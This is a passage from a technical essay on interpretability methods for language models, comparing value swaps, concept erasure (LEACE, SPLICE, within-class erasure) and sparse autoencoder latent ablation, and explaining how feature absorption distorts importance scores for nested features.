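Defenders of deletion can reply that a swap measures how sensitive a model is to the difference between two values, not how much it relies on the feature being present. Suppose a model judges whether a sentence is complete. "The bird sang" and "The bird sings" are complete, but "The bird singing" is not. The model's answer depends on whether the verb has a tense, but not on whether that tense is past or present. Swapping past for present would therefore give tense a score of zero, while replacing "sang" with "singing" would reveal the dependence. Because the score depends on which two values are swapped, the experimenter has to choose them well.

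Scores from swaps and deletions are also on different scales. A model that has lost the subject's number has to guess the verb form and should be right about half the time, while a model with the wrong number should be wrong nearly every time. In the experiment by Canby and colleagues, BERT's accuracy was 98.62% before any edit, and AlterRep reduced it to nearly zero at most settings. Some of AlterRep's greater effect is therefore what we would expect from any successful swap, and doesn't mean that deletion underestimated how much BERT uses number.

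A swap also needs a natural alternative value. Tense has one, but a question about nerve agents could become a question about pesticides, medicines or paint, and each choice would measure a different contrast. Deletion makes most sense when a feature can be absent. Toker and colleagues had three artificial datasets with known effects, but tested LEACE only on the medical posts, where erasing a symptom means that the patient doesn't have it. The other two datasets involve job applications and interviews with nurses. Every applicant has some age and some level of education, so an erasure can't be compared with a version of the text that lacks them.

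### When the swapped direction carries other features

The direction used for a swap can be confounded too. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows why this is hard to detect. In its example, a language model uses only two verb forms, "goes" (70% of the time) and "walk" (30%). One coordinate of the model's representations encodes singular or plural, and another encodes which verb it is. Deleting the first coordinate is clearly the right way to remove grammatical number. But the choice of verb still reveals whether the form is singular, so all 0.88 bits of information about grammatical number remain. Removing them requires deleting the verb's identity as well.

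To avoid this problem, they break the correlation when they measure the information. They split each representation into a concept part and a remainder, then randomly pair concept parts from some texts with remainders from others. In these mixtures, the choice of verb no longer predicts grammatical number. They can then measure how much the remainder still influences the grammatical number of the model's next word, and how much the concept part influences anything else.

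They applied this to single directions that LEACE had found in versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2, for grammatical number, French grammatical gender and opinions in restaurant reviews. Deleting a direction removed an average of 64% of the information about its concept. But even once the concept's value was known, the deleted direction still carried, on average, 23% as much information about the next word as the whole representation did. Swapping a value along such a direction would change some of that information too.

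Random mixing produces contradictory combinations when features are nested. In the worked example, half of all words are not verbs and a quarter are past-tense verbs, so one mixture in eight would combine "past tense" with "not a verb". The model has never processed such a combination, so its response may be weak evidence of how it uses tense. Mixing parts only among verbs would avoid these combinations, as sibling swaps do.

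Guerner and colleagues also compared deletion and swapping along the same directions. They used CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews that people rewrote to change one aspect, such as the food or the service. The change in a sentiment classifier's output between the two versions serves as the true effect. The error measures how far the direction of the estimated effect is from that of the true effect, where 0 means they point the same way and 1 means they are unrelated. For five-star ratings, replacing LEACE's deletion with a swap lowered the error from 0.77 to 0.58 in BERT and from 0.83 to 0.59 in RoBERTa, a similar model. The gains were much smaller with INLP's directions, from 0.60 to 0.54 in BERT and from 0.59 to 0.56 in RoBERTa. Neither kind of edit worked in GPT-2, where the errors were all about 1.

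This is some of the best evidence for swapping, since both edits used the same directions and the researchers had a reference to check them against. But other tests show that changing a value is not enough by itself. Toker and colleagues also had a language model rewrite each medical post to change one symptom. This is a swap made in the text instead of in the representation, and it did no better than LEACE. Its error was 0.67, against 0.65, and it correctly identified which of two changes mattered more only 36% of the time, against 46%. (The averages aren't quite comparable, because LEACE couldn't be run on the one closed model in the study.)

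Toker and colleagues think the rewrites failed because they imitate how a person would edit a post, whereas the true effects come from the process that generated the post. In that process, changing one symptom can change others that depend on it, so a rewrite that alters too little or too much will give the wrong effect, even if it sounds natural. The method that did best compares existing posts instead of editing them, so it uses only combinations of symptoms that could occur.

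## The case for removing only what the narrow feature adds

Some features have no natural alternative value to swap in, so the third response still uses deletion but removes less. It removes only the difference between "past-tense verb" and "verb", rather than everything that separates past-tense verbs from all other words.

In the worked example that difference is $v$, the tense direction, and deleting it doesn't change the broad score. Some theory and a fair amount of measurement suggest that language models also keep what a narrow feature adds roughly separate from the broad feature, though the separation in a real network might be less neat than in the example.

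### A right angle between parent and child

The theory comes from Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They study the last step of a language model, which compares the final representation $\lambda(x)$ of a text with a stored vector $\gamma(y)$ for every word $y$ in the vocabulary. The larger the dot product, the more probable the word:

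$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y'))}$$

Angles in this space mean little by themselves. If we multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix $A$, and every representation by the inverse of $A$'s transpose, the dot products and the model's predictions stay the same, but the angles between word vectors change. So whether two features are at right angles depends on the choice of $A$. Park and colleagues choose the matrix that puts features at right angles when they can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to. This choice defines what they call the causal inner product, which they approximate by whitening the word vectors. LEACE also whitens, but it uses the covariance of the representations it edits, not of the word vectors.

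They then set a strict condition for a vector that represents a feature such as "animal". Adding the vector to a representation must make animal words more likely, but it must not change the odds of mammals relative to birds, or affect any other distinction that is nested inside "animal" or independent of it. Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with the animal vector, and every other word must have a dot product of zero once the origin is in the right place. If "cat" and "dog" had different dot products, adding the vector would favour one over the other. The shared value also gives the vector a definite length, so subtracting one feature's vector from another's makes sense.

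Subtract "animal" from "mammal". The difference has one dot product with all mammal words, a second with all other animal words, and zero with everything else, so it encodes the contrast between mammals and other animals. Adding the animal vector must not affect that contrast. Under the causal inner product, this means that the two are at right angles:

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \;\perp\; \ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}$$

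An experimenter could therefore subtract any amount of the difference without changing how far a representation extends along "animal".

Park and colleagues don't expect training to produce vectors that meet the condition exactly. They tested how closely it holds in Gemma 2B, a small open language model from Google, using WordNet, a database that sorts English words into nested categories. For each of 593 noun and 364 verb categories, they fitted a vector to 70% of the words and tested it on the rest. In theory, members of a category should score 1 and other words 0. The held-out members scored near 1 and random words near 0. Across the noun categories, the cosine between the parent vector and the child-minus-parent vector was close to 0. Results were similar for the verb categories and for a second model, LLaMA-3 8B.

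The choice of inner product matters here. Without whitening, the cosines in Gemma were not close to 0. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) also reports that a model's word vectors yielded no meaningful features until the researchers whitened them.

Park and colleagues also edited Gemma's representations. Adding the vector that leads from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, while the log-odds of reptiles over mammals changed by only −0.06 on average. The second change varied across word pairs, with a standard deviation of 1.22. The test also moves the broad feature and checks the narrow ones, which is the reverse of what we need.

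### Right angles among nonsense words

Vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions tend to be nearly at right angles anyway, so the finding could be trivial. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made this objection and reported that the pattern occurs practically everywhere. Park replied to the post, agreed that the first version of the experiments had lacked baselines, and described two new ones.

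The first pairs each child with a random parent, which moves the cosines well away from 0. Features that aren't nested also behave differently. For the post's example of "sadness" and "joy", Park found a cosine of 0.68 between "sadness" and the difference of the two.

The second baseline is a bigger problem for the theory. Park and colleagues shuffled the word vectors, so a "category" became a nonsense list such as dog, sandwich and running, and its parent became a longer list containing those words. The right angle remained. Averaging alone can explain this. For example, a parent might contain four unrelated words whose vectors have equal length and are at right angles to one another, and its child might contain the first two. Written as weights on the four words, the child's average is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0, 0)$ and the parent's is $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14)$. The difference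 is $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14, -\tfrac14, -\tfrac14)$, whose dot product with the parent is zero.

To separate the effect of meaning from the effect of one word list containing the other, they fitted each vector to its own random 70% of the words, so that the parent's list no longer contained all of the child's. The right angles disappeared for the nonsense categories, with cosines falling to around −0.2, but remained for the real ones. This is decent evidence that Gemma's geometry reflects the meaning of the categories and not only how the lists overlap.

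This dispute matters less for ablation than it might seem, because deleting what the narrow feature adds leaves the parent intact if the two are at right angles, whatever produced the angle. The nonsense lists do show that a right angle is weak evidence that a network computes with the two parts separately.

### Tests and refinements from 2026

Shang and colleagues found a right angle between the parent vector and the child-minus-parent vector at every layer. Park and colleagues could test only the last layer, because their inner product is defined only there. But Shang and colleagues computed each category's vector as the average of its members, so the right angle may again arise partly because the parent's members include the child's.

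They also found that the vector from "mammal" to "dog" and the vector from "mammal" to another of its children had a cosine of about −0.30, so they point partly away from each other. Some of this is arithmetic, because if a parent is the average of its children, their differences from it must sum to zero. Still, deleting what "dog" adds to "mammal" will also disturb the representations of other mammals, even if "mammal" itself is unaffected.

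*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) offers a simpler explanation of the geometry. Words close together in the WordNet hierarchy tend to appear near each other in text, and this tendency falls roughly exponentially with their distance in the hierarchy. Nava and Wyart prove that word vectors built from such statistics separate broad branches first, such as plants from animals, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish. They confirmed this in word2vec, whose much simpler word vectors depend only on which words occur together, and found the same structure in Gemma.

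They then ran Park and colleagues' test on artificial vectors computed only from the fitted exponential curve. The child-minus-parent vectors were nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular to their parents, even though the artificial data contained no noise. So the geometry doesn't require a mechanism that keeps broad and narrow features apart for the model's benefit, and we shouldn't expect the separation to be perfect. A small deviation does little harm. If the cosine between the deleted direction and the parent is 0.1, deletion changes the parent's score by a tenth of the amount deleted. The cosine with the broad direction is 0.55 for $\tfrac{2}{3}u + v$, the direction that ordinary erasure removes in the worked example.

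The middle layers look less tidy. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied four models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, using chains such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia. For each level of the hierarchy, they fitted a linear map from the child's representation in a middle layer to its parent's. They tested the maps on held-out branches, for instance on Asia and Africa after fitting on the other continents. In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps' accuracy at picking the right parent ranged from 52% for research topics to 93% for organisations.

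Sakata and colleagues also swapped parents, subtracting "part of France" from the representation of Paris and adding "part of Germany". This made the new parent more probable than the old one in 35% to 67% of cases, depending on the subject area. For example, a swap made "soccer player" the more probable parent for Hank Aaron, but LeBron James remained a basketball player. The method worked best with 150 to 250 dimensions, out of several thousand, and swaps learned in one subject area often failed in another. A single child-minus-parent direction may therefore miss part of what a middle layer encodes about a narrow feature. The swap experiments also did not test whether the broader categories further up the chain stayed intact.

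### Erasing tense only among verbs

An experimenter who wants to remove only what the narrow feature adds doesn't need the causal inner product, or even a right angle. It is enough to change the label. Ordinary erasure removes everything that varies with $N$, the label for "past-tense verb". Replace $N$ with the part of it that the broad label $B$ does not predict:

$$\tilde N = N - \mathbb{E}[N \mid B]$$

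In the worked example, half of the verbs are in the past tense, so $\mathbb{E}[N \mid B]$ is $\tfrac12$ for verbs and 0 for other words. The new label is $\tfrac12$ for "sang", $-\tfrac12$ for "sings" and 0 for "song". Its average is zero among verbs and also among non-verbs, so it has no covariance with $B$. Its covariance with the representation $x = B\,u + N\,v$ is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x, \tilde N) = \mathbb{E}[B\tilde N]\,u + \mathbb{E}[N\tilde N]\,v = 0 \cdot u + \tfrac18\,v$$

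The broad direction has dropped out, and all that remains to erase is $v$. LEACE accepts any numerical label, so we can give it $\tilde N$ in place of $N$. It subtracts $(N - \tfrac12 B)\,v$ from each representation, with these results:

| Word | New label $\tilde N$ | Before | After | Broad score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| song | 0 | $0$ | $0$ | 0 |
| sings | −1/2 | $u$ | $u + \tfrac12 v$ | 1 |
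| sang | 1/2 | $u + v$ | $u + \tfrac12 v$ | 1 |

Both kinds of verb move to the average verb, and "song" stays where it was. The model still identifies every verb, so tense correctly gets an importance score of zero, compared with 12.5 points when LEACE erases $N$ itself.

To be useful, the within-class erasure must also lower accuracy when a model does depend on tense. Suppose a second model answers "past tense" when a word extends more than 0.5 along $v$. After the within-class erasure, all verbs sit exactly on that threshold and the model can only guess, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. Ordinary LEACE moves every word to 0.25 along $v$, so the model never answers "past tense", which also gives 75% accuracy. Both erasures lower accuracy by 25 points in the model that uses tense, but only ordinary LEACE also lowers it in the model that doesn't.

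In a real network, the covariance with $\tilde N$ is a multiple of the difference between the average past-tense verb and the average of the other verbs. Words that aren't verbs no longer affect the direction. The erasure doesn't disturb the broad score as long as that score is the same, on average, for past-tense verbs as for other verbs. If a network scores "sang" a little higher than "sings", the erasure will remove that difference, so it will still disturb the broad score somewhat. The floor on the damage still applies, but it now depends on the correlation between the broad score and $\tilde N$, which should be much smaller than the correlation with $N$.

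The method extends to a full set of fine labels, which is where ordinary erasure did the most harm. For a fine label $z$ that belongs to the coarse label $w$, subtract from its indicator the average within $w$. The covariance with $x$ is then

$$P(z)\,(\mu_z - \mu_w)$$

where $\mu_z$ and $\mu_w$ are the average representations of the fine and the coarse class. This is a child-minus-parent vector again, with averages in place of Park and colleagues' fitted vectors. Erasing all of these vectors moves the average of each fine class onto the average of its coarse class. The coarse classes stay apart from one another unless the differences between them happen to be combinations of the erased vectors. If the 45 fine part-of-speech tags in *Amnesic Probing* subdivided the 12 coarse ones perfectly, this would mean deleting at most 33 directions, because the differences within each coarse class cancel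 out.

### What stays predictable

The narrow feature is no longer linearly guarded, because the representation still encodes whether a word is a verb, which is evidence about $N$. Ordinary erasure would also remove that evidence, which would damage the broad feature.

Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to hide a patient's diagnosis may not be satisfied if the representation still shows that the patient has a lung disease. The same applies to erasing "question about nerve agents" if the representation still shows that the question is about chemistry. But someone who wants to know the narrow feature's own contribution has to hold the broad feature fixed, which preserves whatever the broad feature reveals about the narrow one.

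The experimenter also has to choose the broad feature, and the score depends on that choice. If the broad class is "word", every input belongs to it, so $\mathbb{E}[N \mid B]$ is constant and the method reduces to ordinary erasure. If it is "verb with a tense" instead of "verb", forms such as "singing" drop out of the comparison, and the erasure removes only the contrast between past and present. Most narrow features fall within several nested broader ones, so a score for "past-tense verb" is incomplete unless it is reported with the broad feature that the experimenter held fixed.

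### Earlier methods that protect a second feature

Parts of this idea are already in use. In a refinement of its method, *Null It Out* trains each gender probe on a single profession, which makes a similar comparison within a class. CausaLM, which estimated the effect of gender while preserving race, goes further by retraining the model. Feder and colleagues train it against an adversary that tries to predict the concept they want to remove. They choose which other concepts to preserve by drawing a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what in the problem. For tense, such a graph would presumably mark "verb" as something to preserve. As we saw, completely removing the fine tags while preserving the coarse ones is impossible, but training against an adversary that is given only verbs would not require that. The adversary could learn to detect tense, and training against it would remove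 tense without pushing the model to lose what separates verbs from nouns.

Another approach is to estimate the directions of the unwanted feature and those of the task together, so that neither set absorbs the other. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) does this. In one experiment where the two were strongly correlated ($\rho = 0.9$), the method reached 80.3% accuracy on the combination of feature and task where it performed worst, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training. According to Holstege and colleagues, this method and others like it give up linear guardedness to preserve more of the task information.

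No one seems to have published a comparison of within-class and ordinary erasure on nested features. Such a comparison would need only the data and code from the BERT experiments, and would show how much of the 23 points that LEACE measured for fine tags is due to distinctions such as tense.

### SPLICE: full erasure with a protected label

Holstege and colleagues try to avoid the trade. Their eraser, SPLICE, is the one mentioned earlier that removes one feature while preserving the covariance with a label the user wants to protect. Let $z$ be the feature to erase and $y$ the label to protect, and let $\Sigma_{xz}$ and $\Sigma_{xy}$ be their covariances with the representation. SPLICE looks for the smallest edit whose matrix $P$ meets two constraints:

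$$P\,\Sigma_{xz} = 0 \qquad\qquad P\,\Sigma_{xy} = \Sigma_{xy}$$

The kernel constraint, on the left, is the one LEACE has, and it guarantees linear guardedness. The range constraint, on the right, requires the edited representations to vary with $y$ exactly as the originals did. The solution is

$$P = W^{+}\,V\,(U^\top V)^{-1}\,U^\top\,W$$

Here $W$ whitens the representations and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. The columns of $U$ span every whitened direction that has no covariance with $z$. The columns of $V$ span the whitened covariance with $y$, plus every direction that has no covariance with either label. In the whitened space, SPLICE moves each point parallel to the covariance with $z$ until it reaches the space spanned by $V$. LEACE moves each point in the same direction, but by the shortest distance, to the space spanned by $U$. If the two covariances are at right angles after whitening,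 $U$ and $V$ span the same space, and the two methods coincide.

In the worked example, with $z = N$ and $y = B$, the constraints fully determine the matrix. It must send $\tfrac23 u + v$ to zero and leave $u + \tfrac12 v$ unchanged, so it sends $u$ to $\tfrac32 u + \tfrac34 v$ and $v$ to $-u - \tfrac12 v$. This gives the broad scores reported earlier, 1.5 for "sings" and 0.5 for "sang", and changes every verb's score by half a point. The variance of these changes is $\tfrac18$, half the variance of the original score. By this measure SPLICE disturbs the broad score more than LEACE (33%) or mean projection (40%), and the model's accuracy, at 87.5%, is no better than with LEACE. Preserving a covariance only constrains an average over verbs, but a model with a fixed readout has to classify each verb separately.

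With a complete set of fine labels, SPLICE has no solution. The proof assumes that, after whitening, the directions that vary with $z$ and those that vary with $y$ share only the zero vector. But the indicator for "verb" is the sum of the indicators for "past-tense verb", "present-tense verb" and the other verb tags, so its covariance with $x$ is the sum of theirs. The kernel constraint sends each verb tag's covariance to zero, and therefore their sum too, while the range constraint requires that sum to stay unchanged.

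Changing the label also solves this. If $z$ holds the fine labels minus their averages within each coarse class, the two constraints conflict only in the unusual case where the within-class differences can reproduce a difference between coarse classes. In the worked example, erasing $\tilde N$ while protecting $B$ gives the same result as LEACE with $\tilde N$, because the two covariances are at right angles after whitening. In a real network the angle may be slightly off, and the range constraint would correct for that.

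### SPLICE on Llama models

Holstege and colleagues tested correlated features, not nested ones. In one experiment, they had three Llama models continue sentences such as "the plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each of 320 professions has a stereotype score, which is high for "plumber", and a factual score, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". They edited only the last layer, erasing the stereotype score while protecting the factual score. The table shows how much a one-point rise in each score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she", so 1 means no effect.

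| Model | Score | Before | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| | Factual | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| | Factual | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| | Factual | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

All three erasers remove most of the stereotype's effect. SAL and LEACE also weaken the factual effect, by more than half in Llama 3. The factual effect is stronger with SPLICE than with LEACE in every model. Holstege and colleagues count this as a success, and it is one for someone who wants a less biased model.

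It is less successful for measuring importance, where the ideal edit would leave the factual effect unchanged. In the two Llama 2 models, SPLICE raised that effect by more than half, while LEACE stayed closer to the original. SPLICE was clearly closer only in Llama 3. SPLICE also overshoots for "sings" in the worked example.

SPLICE helps most when the correlation is strong. In another experiment, Holstege and colleagues used BERT to recognise biographies of professors and varied how often the professors were men. When profession and gender matched in 90% of the biographies, LEACE kept only 7% of the squared size of the covariance with "professor", SAL kept 0.1%, and SPLICE kept all of it. On the full dataset of 28 professions, where they think the link with gender is weaker, SPLICE and LEACE gave almost the same results. Without retraining, BERT's accuracy was 81.3% before erasure, 81.1%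 after SPLICE or LEACE, and 78.4% after SAL.

Most of these edits were to the last layer, and Holstege and colleagues warn that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers. It preserves the protected covariance even when that requires a large edit, so it can distort the representations badly. When they edited the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B, the factual effect rose from 15.71 to 78.17 with SPLICE and to 26.12 with LEACE. In a task where the model must identify which of two people a pronoun refers to, accuracy fell as they applied SPLICE to more layers. They suspect that protecting a label with 40 values, one for each profession, constrains too many directions.

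Part of the difficulty may be that covariance with a label is a poor guide to how later layers use a middle layer's representations. Later layers may depend on directions that hardly vary with the human label "verb". Holstege and colleagues suggest protecting the directions that the model itself uses at that layer, which requires finding them first.

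## The case for ablating learned dictionary features, and how absorption undermines it

Sparse autoencoders learn their directions without labels. If "verb" and "past tense" each get a separate latent, an experimenter can ablate "past tense" and leave "verb" intact, without relying on a probe that might confuse the two. But when features are nested, the training objective favors a dictionary in which the narrow latent also encodes the broad feature.

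### How a sparse autoencoder splits up a representation

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a representation $x$ into a list of latent values $f$, and a decoder, which rebuilds $x$ from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so on any input a latent is either active (it "fires") or exactly zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's output direction, and the columns together make up the dictionary. Dictionaries are large; *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), for example, used 64 latents for every number in the representation.

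With so many latents, there are countless ways to rebuild the same vector. Training favours those that use few latents by minimising

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the number of active latents and how strongly they activate. A newer design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latent values.

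The reconstruction is never perfect. In the dictionaries that Marks and colleagues trained, the error accounted for 1–15% of the variance. They therefore keep the error $\epsilon$ as a separate term, so that inserting the autoencoder doesn't change the model's output:

$$x = \sum_i f_i\,d_i + b_{\text{dec}} + \epsilon$$

To ablate latent $i$, they set $f_i$ to zero and leave the other latents unchanged, which subtracts $f_i\,d_i$ from the representation. The latent's importance is the resulting change in some measure of the output, such as the log-probability of the right answer. Running the model again for every latent would take too long, so they estimate the change from gradients at ten points between the latent's actual value and zero.

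In the worked example, the ideal dictionary would have a "verb" latent with output direction $u$ and a "past-tense" latent with output direction $v$. Ablating the past-tense latent would remove only $v$, so tense would correctly score zero. Erasing tense only among verbs gave the same result but required labels for both features.

### Sparse feature circuits and SHIFT

Marks and colleagues used these scores to find which latents Pythia-70M, a small language model, needs to match verbs to their subjects. Fewer than 100 latents and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas around 1,500 of the model's own units were needed to account for half. Ablating only a few latents destroyed the model's ability to do the task.

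Their best evidence for ablating latents comes from SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), which uses no labels for the unwanted feature. They trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses only, so that gender predicted profession perfectly. They then did the following:

1. They estimated every latent's effect on the classifier's accuracy and kept the 67 that mattered most.
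2. They looked at the text that activated each one and the words it made more likely, and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession.
3. They ablated those 55.
4. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biographies.

They tested the resulting classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The table shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's profession, how often it matched their gender (ideally 50%), and its accuracy on the group it classified worst.

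| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 latents chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 of the model's own units chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This result is impressive because gender and profession were perfectly correlated in the training biographies, so an eraser fitted to them could not have separated the two. The autoencoder could, presumably because its own training text included many women who weren't nurses. General text doesn't offer the same help with nested features, since every past-tense verb is also a verb. SHIFT also removes 55 latents together, so it doesn't require an estimate of how much each one contributed, whereas an importance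 score for a single latent does.

Later work supports the method in other ways. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports that ablating small sets of latents in three kinds of dictionary lowered a model's accuracy on tasks explained in its prompt. The drop ranged from 4.3 to 82.1 points across all 12 combinations of task and dictionary. In the combination with the 4.3-point drop, ablating the same number of random latents that fired about as often lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Ablation can also find latents that a probe would miss. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports 548 cases in which ablating a latent had a non-negligible effect. In 213 of them, the latent never fired at the final position, the only one the probe read.

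### How absorption works

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that dictionaries fail systematically when features are nested. Their standard example is the word "short", which starts with S. A clean dictionary would fire two latents for it, "starts with S" and "short". A sparser one adds the "starts with S" direction to the output of the "short" latent and leaves the "starts with S" latent silent on that word. This change, which they call feature absorption, gives an equally good reconstruction with one active latent instead of two.

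They prove that the penalty favours absorption, using two directions at right angles, which we can take to be $u$ and $v$ from the worked example. Let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The "past-tense" latent still detects $v$, but its output direction becomes $v + \delta u$. The "verb" latent still has output direction $u$, but it now detects $u - \delta v$, so it fires at $1 - \delta$ on "sang". Adding up the two outputs for "sang" gives

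$$(1 - \delta)\,u + (v + \delta u) = u + v$$

The reconstruction is exact for any $\delta$. The average penalty, leaving out the factor $\lambda$, is

$$P(\text{sings}) \times 1 + P(\text{sang}) \times (2 - \delta)$$

This falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, so nothing stops training from going all the way to 1.

| | Clean dictionary ($\delta = 0$) | Full absorption ($\delta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Output direction of "verb" latent | $u$ | $u$ |
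| Output direction of "past-tense" latent | $v$ | $u + v$ |
| Active on "sings" | "verb" | "verb" |
| Active on "sang" | "verb" and "past-tense" | "past-tense" |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Average penalty | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The proof lets the absorbing latent's output direction grow longer, but absorption lowers the sparsity penalty even without this freedom. If every output direction must have length 1, as in the dictionaries of Marks and colleagues, the "past-tense" latent has to fire at about 1.41 to rebuild "sang", which still incurs a smaller penalty than two latents each firing at 1.

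Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training small autoencoders on artificial data with four known features. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four exactly. When one feature could occur only with another, the autoencoder learned the absorbed solution for that pair and recovered the other two correctly. Dropping the penalty doesn't help, because a TopK-style dictionary can use the latent it saves to reconstruct something else.

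When the broad feature varied in strength, they found partial absorption, with the "broad" latent firing at 0.22 instead of 1. Some partial absorption remained even when the narrow feature occurred without the broad one 5% of the time.

### How absorption changes importance scores

Under full absorption, ablating the "past-tense" latent subtracts $u + v$ from "sang" and leaves nothing. "Sang" is then represented like "song", so the model in the worked example classifies it as "not a verb", even though the model doesn't use tense. Past-tense verbs are a quarter of all words, so accuracy falls to 75%.

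Ablating the "verb" latent should make the model miss every verb, but under full absorption the model misses only "sings", because the latent didn't activate on "sang" even before the ablation.

| Ablated latent | Score in a clean dictionary | Score under full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "verb" | 50 points | 25 points |
| "past-tense" | 0 points | 25 points |

Absorption has moved 25 points from the broad feature to the narrow one. Ablating an absorbing latent removes the whole broad score of past-tense verbs, while LEACE removes half of it, so the error in the score for tense is twice as large as with LEACE. Both dictionaries reconstruct every word perfectly, so the experimenter can't detect the problem from the reconstruction error.

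The distortion could be worse in a real dictionary. If many common verbs had their own latents, and each had absorbed "verb", the "verb" latent would fire only on the remaining verbs. Its ablation score might be close to zero even if the model relied on "verb" all the time. Ablating all of these latents together would still give the right total, which may be partly why SHIFT works.

Partial absorption produces the same error less visibly. With $\delta = 0.4$, ablating the "past-tense" latent lowers the broad score of "sang" to 0.6. The model still answers correctly, so its accuracy doesn't change, but a finer measure of the output would reveal the damage.

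A general check for collateral damage can miss the effect of absorption. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) proposes ablation specificity, which divides the change in a latent's target feature by the average change in every other feature. A value near 1 indicates indiscriminate damage. If "verb" is the only other feature, an absorbing "past-tense" latent scores 1, as it should, because ablating it changes both features equally. If nine unrelated features that the ablation doesn't affect are included, the average change drops to a tenth and the same latent scores 10. For nested features, it would be better to report the change in the broad feature by itself.

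### The word "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model by prompting Google's Gemma 2 2B for the first letters of words. Each prompt contained a few solved examples followed by a new word. They measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. They used dictionaries that Google DeepMind had published, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

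One dictionary for layer 3 had a latent that looked like a detector for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines how many of its detections are right with how many cases it finds, was 0.81 out of 1. It fired on most words beginning with S, but not on "short". A different latent, which responded to variants of "short", fired on that word instead. This second latent's output direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent did on other words.

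They then ablated each active latent, one at a time. Ablating the "short" latent lowered the model's score for the right letter by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. In a second run, they first removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent's output, so that ablating the latent would leave "starts with S" in place, and the ablation no longer had a significant effect.

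This is the clearest measurement in a language model so far of how nesting inflates an ablation score. The ordinary procedure ranks the "short" latent as by far the most important one for spelling this word, but the latent's own contribution is close to nothing when the broad feature is held fixed. The result covers only one word, and the researchers used the second run to confirm the mechanism, not to correct scores in general.

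To find out how common absorption is, they defined an absorption rate for each letter. They collected words that the probe classified correctly but on which all the main latents for that letter were silent. They counted absorption if the latent with the largest ablation effect had a cosine of at least 0.025 with the probe and beat the runner-up by at least 1.0. Then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{words with absorption}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

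They found absorption in all of the several hundred dictionaries they tested, including some they trained themselves on models from Meta and Alibaba. The rate was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries, but no setting of size or sparsity eliminated absorption. The rate also varied widely from letter to letter, with no clear pattern across layers.

These rates are probably too low. The measure doesn't count cases in which two latents share the absorbed direction, or in which the main latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, because by then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will answer, so ablating latents at the original word has little effect. The benchmark suite SAEBench avoids this problem by measuring how much of the probe's direction each latent supplies, as *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting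 compressed models* (2025) describes. That works at any layer, but it doesn't use ablation, so it can't show how much a latent's importance score has changed.

Absorption can also interfere with value swaps. Chanin and colleagues tried to change a word's first letter by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. With the best dictionaries, this often had a substantial effect at layers 7 to 9, but some words changed completely and others not at all. Absorption would produce this pattern, because switching off a latent that is already inactive does nothing.

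### Feature hedging

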